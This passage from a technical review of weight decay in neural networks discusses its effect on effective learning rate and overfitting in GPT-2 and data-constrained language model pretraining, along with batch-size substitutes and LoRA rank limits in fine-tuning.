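| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.022 | 4.4 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 14.2 | 0.0071 | 9.3 | 0.0107 |
| 100,000 | 44.7 | 0.0022 | 10 | 0.01 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the benefit of weight decay comes from small norms in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. Weight decay raised the accuracy of a ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from decaying the convolutional layers, where normalisation makes the size of the weights irrelevant to the output. Decaying only the last layer, the only one where smaller weights restrict the function, made no significant difference.

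They then trained without decay but rescaled each layer after every pass to the norm it had in the run with decay. This recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, and adding decay to the last layer recovered the rest. Khodak and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on a factorised ResNet20 and got the same result.

This rescaling cannot separate the effect of rank from that of the effective learning rate. If the loss does not depend on the scale of W, and a run without decay matches the effective learning rate of a run with decay at every step, then W differs between the two runs only in scale. Its singular values therefore have the same proportions in both runs, and its effective rank is the same. Ordinary decay on such a layer can lower the effective rank only by changing the effective learning rate, and a suitable learning-rate schedule would lower it just as much. Factor decay and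 spectral weight decay, by contrast, change the proportions directly.

### GPT-2 trained in one pass

An image classifier that sees each picture hundreds of times is at real risk of overfitting. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on about 3.3 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The model saw nearly all of this text at most once. Its generalisation gap was close to zero even without weight decay, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent.

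A decay of 0.1 or 0.3 nevertheless gave a lower final training loss than no decay. An explicit penalty cannot lower the training loss if training reaches the minimum, so the decay must have helped training get further in the available steps.

To check this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained the model without decay but changed its learning rate during training so that the effective learning rate matched that of a run with decay. In 32-bit precision, the matched run reproduced the whole loss curve of the run with decay. In bfloat16, which stores numbers with 7 fraction bits instead of 23, the matched run diverged partway through. Decay therefore has a practical benefit that matching the effective learning rate does not provide. When the model was trained on longer passages of text with a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training, while those with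 decay stayed stable.

The loss curves also crossed. Runs with decay had a higher loss for most of training and overtook the others near the end. D'Angelo and colleagues explain this with a standard result for gradient descent on a squared-error problem with noisy gradients. After t steps, the excess loss is at most of the order of

(1 − ημ)ᵗ‖w₀ − w\*‖² + ησ²,

where w₀ is the starting point, w\* the best weights, μ the smallest curvature of the loss and σ² the variance of the gradient noise. Optimisation researchers call the first term bias and the second variance. Let μ = 0.01, σ² = 1 and the squared starting distance be 100. After 500 steps, η = 0.1 leaves a bias of 60.6 and a variance of 0.1, while η = 1 leaves 0.7 and 1. A high learning rate covers the distance quickly but keeps the weights jittering, and lowering it at the end removes most of the jitter without losing the progress.

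An optimiser's bias and variance differ from the estimator's bias and variance discussed in the first section. An estimator's variance is the scatter between models fitted to different training sets, whereas an optimiser's variance comes from the random choice of batches, even with a fixed training set. An optimiser's bias shrinks as training continues, but the bias that a penalty adds to an estimator remains however long one trains. In GPT-2, weight decay lowered the optimiser's bias by keeping the effective learning rate high. It did not trade a worse fit for less sensitivity to the training sample.

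Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed this much more precisely. They trained language models of up to a billion weights with very different learning rates and weight norms but the same ratio between them. In each of 26 comparisons, they averaged the difference between the loss curves over training. The median was 0.0025, and every average was below 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one typical set-up produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016. When they matched a run without weight decay to one with a decay of 0.1 by adjusting only the learning rate, the average difference was 0.0048.

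In another run, Liu and colleagues kept the norm close to that of a run with a decay of 0.3 for the early part of training, then let it grow faster. The final loss was lower than with ordinary decay, even though the weights ended up larger. The improvement came from a high effective learning rate early on and a low one at the end.

The reason for the close match remains unclear. A transformer's loss depends somewhat on the scale of its weights, so the derivation above does not strictly apply. Fixing the adjustable scale factors in the normalisation layers should bring the model closer to the case the derivation assumes, but in models without extra normalisation of the queries and keys, doing so raised the average difference from 0.0052 to 0.0184. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss. Two models with the same loss curve can have different weights and perform differently on later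 tasks.

### Is weight decay ever an explicit regulariser?

D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". In their conclusion they call it "seldom valuable" in that role, which fits the evidence better.

Some newer work supports the idea that weight decay affects the dynamics of training. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied the sharpest curvature of the loss, which in ordinary gradient descent tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay near that level. Decay slowed this rise in every network they tried. In convolutional networks, it also damped the oscillations that follow. In fully connected networks, strong decay kept the curvature well below the usual level, at about 80 instead of 100 in one case. Treating decay as a term added to the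 loss predicts a shift of only 0.02. These experiments used 5,000 images and concern stability more than test error.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that a weight decay of 0.5 mostly beat 0.1 in short runs, but not in the longest runs, which used 16.8 billion tokens. This is consistent both with faster early progress, which matters most when training is short, and with the classical argument, which predicts that the best penalty gets weaker as the amount of data grows.

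There are also clear exceptions to "never". In ridge regression and in the network with quadratic activations, the penalty lowers test error by changing the solution, and the theory gives the exact amount. The BERT experiments with wrong labels are a more modern exception, because most of the gain came from penalising the distance from the pretrained weights. This penalty restricts the direction of a layer's weights as well as their norm, so rescaling the weights cannot remove its effect, even if normalisation follows the layer.

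The benefit of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG16 without normalisation layers on CIFAR-10. Weight decay raised its accuracy from 83.2 to 84.9 per cent under plain stochastic gradient descent, and from 83.9 to 89.8 per cent under K-FAC, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to an estimate of the loss's curvature. For a linear network, they proved that weight decay under one version of K-FAC amounts to a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian with respect to the inputs. This penalty explicitly restricts the function the network computes, but the proof does not extend to the VGG16.

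Even after one pass through the data, a language model has a somewhat lower loss on its training text than on new text. The loss that developers log during training doesn't show this gap, because it is measured on text the model has not yet learned from and is therefore close to a test loss. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han and colleagues instead measured the finished model's loss on its training text. They found that the gap narrowed with stronger decay, so decay did reduce overfitting in these models.

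A recent theory describes one way weight decay could improve generalisation after a network has fitted its training data. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) split the error on new data into three parts, which come from the data, imperfect fitting, and how much the learned function varies between training points. Under their assumptions, gradient descent with weight decay first reaches a good fit, and the variation can keep falling if training continues long enough. This would explain delayed generalisation, or grokking, in which test error improves long after training error reaches its minimum. Their results are upper limits on each part of the error, so they show when such an improvement can happen but not how large it is.

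Decay on the query and key matrices favours low rank in their product in a way that no learning-rate schedule reproduces exactly. If this had a large effect on the loss at ordinary decay strengths, matching the effective learning rate could not have brought the runs with and without decay to within 0.005 of each other. The remaining difference could still include a small effect, whether helpful or harmful.

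## Language models trained on scarce and on plentiful data

In the one-coefficient example, the best penalty is v/θ², so it grows as data become scarcer. For a language model, whether data are scarce depends on the model's size, because a model with more weights has more ways to fit chance patterns in its training text. Recent pretraining experiments support this prediction for weight decay. The best value was near the usual 0.1 when text was plentiful, and as high as 3.2 when a large model trained repeatedly on a small amount of text.

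### One pass and many passes

In one-pass training, every batch is new to the model, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the direction that lowers the loss on all text from the same source. When training repeats a fixed dataset, the gradient from the second pass onwards points towards a lower loss on that dataset, including its peculiarities.

Suppose one weight affects a single training example and also some new inputs. The weight starts at its ideal value, zero, but noise of variance 1 shifts the value that best fits the example. Each visit to the example moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to that best-fitting value. After one pass, the weight has moved 10 per cent of the way, which adds 0.01 to the squared error on the new inputs. After 16 passes, it has moved 81 per cent of the way and adds 0.66. Applying weight decay with λ = 1 at each visit keeps the weight from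 moving more than halfway, and the added error after 16 passes is 0.24. The decay makes no difference after a single pass, because the weight starts at zero.

### The best decay for 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They trained LLaMA-type models of four sizes on 200 million tokens of web text. With weight decay fixed at 0.1, they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for each size. The best loss on new text was 3.75, and the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million.

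They then tuned the decay as well. Starting from a first guess, they moved one setting at a time to the next value up or down, and stopped when no single move lowered the validation loss. The table gives the final settings and the product of learning rate η and decay λ, the fraction by which AdamW shrinks the weights at each step at the peak learning rate.

| Weights | Tokens per weight | Best decay λ | Best learning rate η | Passes | ηλ |
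|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.33 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 0.33 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.0032 |

With these settings, the 300-million-weight model reached a loss of 3.57, and every increase in size lowered the loss further. The losses roughly followed 3.43 + 0.05/N, where N is the number of weights in billions, which gives about 3.47 for the largest model. The figure of 3.43, which the paper compares with 3.75, is an extrapolation to an infinitely large model.

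Keeping the decay at 0.1 would wrongly suggest that models beyond 600 million weights are worse when text is scarce. Kim and colleagues also tried 0.8, the best value for the smallest model, at every size, but the loss still did not fall steadily as models grew. The largest model had fewer layers than the next largest, 16 against 24, which may have contributed to its poor result at 0.1, but tuning the decay for each size was enough to make the loss fall steadily.

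When the search was repeated with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, the best decay rose with model size and fell with the amount of text. When both grew in proportion, it stayed near 0.8.

The training losses suggest that strong decay helped by preventing overfitting. With the decay at 0.1, more passes always lowered the training loss but eventually raised the validation loss. When every model made four passes, the larger models had lower training losses but higher validation losses.

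Two other results fit the bias-variance argument. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained from different random seeds, which removes some of the variance without any penalty, so its members should need less decay than a model used alone. In nearly every setting, the best ensembles used half the decay and twice the passes of the best single model. Kim and colleagues also trained a 300-million-weight model on the real text mixed with billions of tokens that earlier models had generated. With this larger supply of text, the best decay fell from 1.6 to 0.1.

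Decay may not have acted only as a penalty. Under strong decay, both training and validation loss fell slowly at first and dropped below those of the weak-decay run near the end, as in GPT-2, so some of the gain may have come from a change in learning speed. But a change in learning rate cannot easily explain the trend with model size. Kim and colleagues retuned the learning rate at every decay, and the product ηλ, which governs the effective learning rate, shows no steady trend in the table, while λ, the strength of the penalty relative to the gradient, rises. This evidence is only suggestive because the search used coarse steps.

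Weight decay did not help when Llama 3.2, a pretrained model with three billion weights, was trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The smallest model in the table had about as much text per weight. A likely reason is that the starting weights already held information from far more text, and ordinary decay pulls them towards zero instead of towards their pretrained values.

### What strong decay costs in a single pass

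Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured both the cost and the benefit of strong decay. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to one billion weights on between 50 million and 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 passes. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training text:

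E + A/N^α + B/T^β + P·R·N/U.

Here N is the number of weights, U the number of different tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and T = U(1 + R) the total number of tokens processed. The first three terms are the Chinchilla law. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, the second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little training text. The last term is new and represents overfitting. It is zero in one-pass training and grows with the number of repeats and the number of weights per token.

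With a decay of 0.1, P is 0.0231. For a model with 250 million weights that makes eight passes over 100 million tokens, the overfitting term is therefore 0.0231 × 7 × 2.5, or about 0.40. A more flexible version of the term fits better and grows faster than the number of repeats, roughly as R^1.7 at this decay.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula separately for four strengths of decay. The last two columns of the table show their fits applied to a model with 250 million weights.

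| Decay | E | P | Loss, one pass over 5 billion tokens | Loss, eight passes over 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.0231 | 2.85 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.0129 | 2.88 | 3.49 |
| 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.0071 | 2.99 | 3.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.0008 | 3.57 | 3.73 |

Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70 per cent, while switching to a more heavily filtered collection of text changed it by only 5 per cent. But stronger decay also raised E, much as a fixed ridge penalty adds a bias that more data cannot remove. One-pass training has no overfitting term to reduce, so when Lovelace and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every budget.

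When the amount of text is fixed, extra computing power can only go into a larger model or more passes over the same text, and both increase overfitting. The best weight decay therefore rises with the compute budget. The next table shows the number of arithmetic operations at which the more flexible formula predicts that each weight decay setting overtakes the one before it.

| Change in best decay | 100 million different tokens | 200 million | 400 million |
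|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 9.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.0 to 3.0 | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | Not within the range studied |

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations are enough to train a model with 250 million weights for roughly seven passes over 100 million tokens. With four times as much text, the same change in decay helps only at about thirteen times the compute.

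Lovelace and colleagues checked the formula by training the models it recommended on 250 million tokens. At 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, it recommended the same size and number of passes for both decay settings, so only the decay differed. Perplexity was 23.38 with a decay of 0.1 and 22.93 with 1.0. With more than three times the compute, at 10¹⁹ operations, the recommended model with weak decay barely improved, to 23.13, while the one with strong decay reached 20.34.

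### Why a little decay still beats none

Strong decay raised the loss in one-pass training, while in the GPT-2 experiments a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 gave a lower loss than none. These results need not conflict, because the two sets of experiments compared different values. Lovelace and colleagues compared 0.1 with 0.5 and above, and never trained without decay. Together the results suggest that loss first falls as decay increases, because a little decay speeds up learning, and then rises as the harm from restricting the weights outweighs the benefit of faster learning.

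In the models of Han and colleagues, the minimum was at a decay of 0.5 or more with 20 tokens per weight and at 0.1 with 140. Lovelace and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every model size and decay. Kim and colleagues found that stronger decay works best with a higher learning rate, so a fixed rate may make strong decay look more harmful than it is.

The effect of weight decay on the loss also depends on the length of training. For a model with 250 million weights trained for one pass over 100 million tokens, the fitted formulas give almost exactly the same loss at decays of 0.1 and 1.0. Such a run has about 1,500 steps, and at this learning rate a decay of 1.0 can shrink the weights by at most about a quarter.

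### Batch size and other substitutes for decay

Other training choices also limit overfitting, and the best weight decay depends on them. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights on a billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. All three models did best with batches of 64 sequences, far fewer than the 512 or more that is usual in one-pass training. For the largest model, reducing the batch from 512 to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977.

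At the best batch size, Min found that weight decay needed much less adjustment than Kim and colleagues had reported. The best value was 0.3 for the largest model, after both the first pass and the twentieth, and 0.1 for the two smaller models. Min's largest model had the same number of tokens per weight (about 0.67) and the same batch size as Kim and colleagues' 300-million-weight model, whose best decay was 1.6. The order of the text probably doesn't explain the difference, because Min still found a best decay of 0.3 when every pass repeated the text in the same order, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The learning-rate schedules differed, which may account for some of the disagreement. In both sets of results, larger models needed more decay, but the best values were very different.

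With batches of 512, the best weight decay for the largest model rose from 0.1 after one pass to 0.3 after more passes. It reached 1.0 when Min recombined the documents into new sequences at each pass, which made 24 passes worthwhile. The batch size partly explains these values, because AdamW applies decay once per step and batches of 512 give an eighth as many steps as batches of 64.

Min suggests that small batches also regularise through the noise in their gradients. After several passes, the model trained with batches of 512 had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss than the one trained with batches of 64, which fits this explanation. However, batches of 16, whose gradients are noisier still, also gave a lower training loss and a higher validation loss than batches of 64. Noise therefore cannot explain all of these results, and Min attributes the result at 16 to the larger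 number of steps, which let the model fit its training text more closely.

This resembles the ridge regression examples in which many weak features already supplied part of the best total penalty, so a smaller λ was needed. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. It used a different method, which adds a loss for predicting the next token when random parts of the input are hidden. This loss penalises neither the norm nor the rank of the weights.

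The results of Kim, Lovelace and Min and their colleagues support the claim that the best weight decay grows as text becomes scarce. They did not measure the rank of any weight matrix, so their results are not evidence that low rank causes the benefit. Strong decay probably lowered the rank of some attention products, as it did for Han and colleagues, but it also shrank every feed-forward matrix, where it is not a nuclear-norm penalty. Andriianov and colleagues tested a direct nuclear-norm penalty in pretraining, but only on fresh text.

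### A hard limit on rank

Fine-tuning with LoRA is a more direct test, because LoRA limits the rank of the change to each weight matrix. If low rank acts as a regulariser, a tight limit should help when there are few examples and hurt when there are many.

The second half of this prediction has good support. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The experiments used one pass over each dataset and the best learning rate for each rank. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but low ranks fell behind as training went on, the lowest ones first. In a smaller test by Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, most ranks kept up with full fine-tuning from 1,000 to 30,000 examples, but ranks 1 and 4 began to trail at 30,000.

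Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, provides much less information per example. Thinking Machines trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each score carries one bit, the model received about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter with three million weights matched full fine-tuning.

These experiments show when a limit on rank does no harm, but they are a weak test of whether it can improve predictions, because a single pass over the data leaves little overfitting to prevent. Some comparisons are less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier study with 10 to 20 random seeds per setting, in which LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

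The number of examples does not alone determine whether low-rank regularisation helps. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning beat LoRA at ranks 32 and 128 on every criterion when an eight-billion-weight model learned to follow multi-step procedures from recorded conversations. Another language model assigned the scores. At rank 128, the average gap was 0.84 for customer support, with 6,264 conversations, and 1.93 for insurance claims, which had only 2,700 conversations but a more complex procedure. We would expect this if the right change to the weights has high rank, because limiting the rank would then add bias even when data are scarce. Optimisation could also explain the gap, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning.

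Two models can reach a similar loss through very different changes to their weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined singular values and found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structures. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* summarises earlier work which found that capturing 90 per cent of the variation in a full fine-tuning update takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. Full fine-tuning therefore does not naturally produce a low-rank change, even on tasks where one would be enough.

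A tight limit on rank helps most clearly on small, noisy datasets. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, Ma (2026) fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers for 40 passes on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, a fifth of them with wrong labels. In the smallest model, DeiT-Tiny, test loss was lowest at rank 1. It rose steeply as the rank approached 24, where the adapter could fit nearly all the training labels, and peaked at rank 64, 0.53 above the minimum. With correct labels, the loss rose only mildly with rank.

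Rank 1 also beat full fine-tuning of the same matrices in three of the four vision models, with a margin of 0.40 in DeiT-Tiny. Full fine-tuning had a slightly lower loss in the fourth and in a seven-billion-weight language model. The advantage of rank 1 fits the bias-variance argument. However, a rank-1 adapter also has less than one per cent as many weights to train, so the experiment does not separate the effect of low rank from that of having few weights.

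Part of the effect of rank came from the way LoRA trains. From rank 192 upwards, an adapter in DeiT-Tiny can represent any change that full fine-tuning can make. But at rank 192 its loss was higher than that of full fine-tuning, and the loss kept falling as Ma raised the rank to 768. The limit on rank cannot explain these differences, so they must come from how training updates the adapter's two factor matrices.
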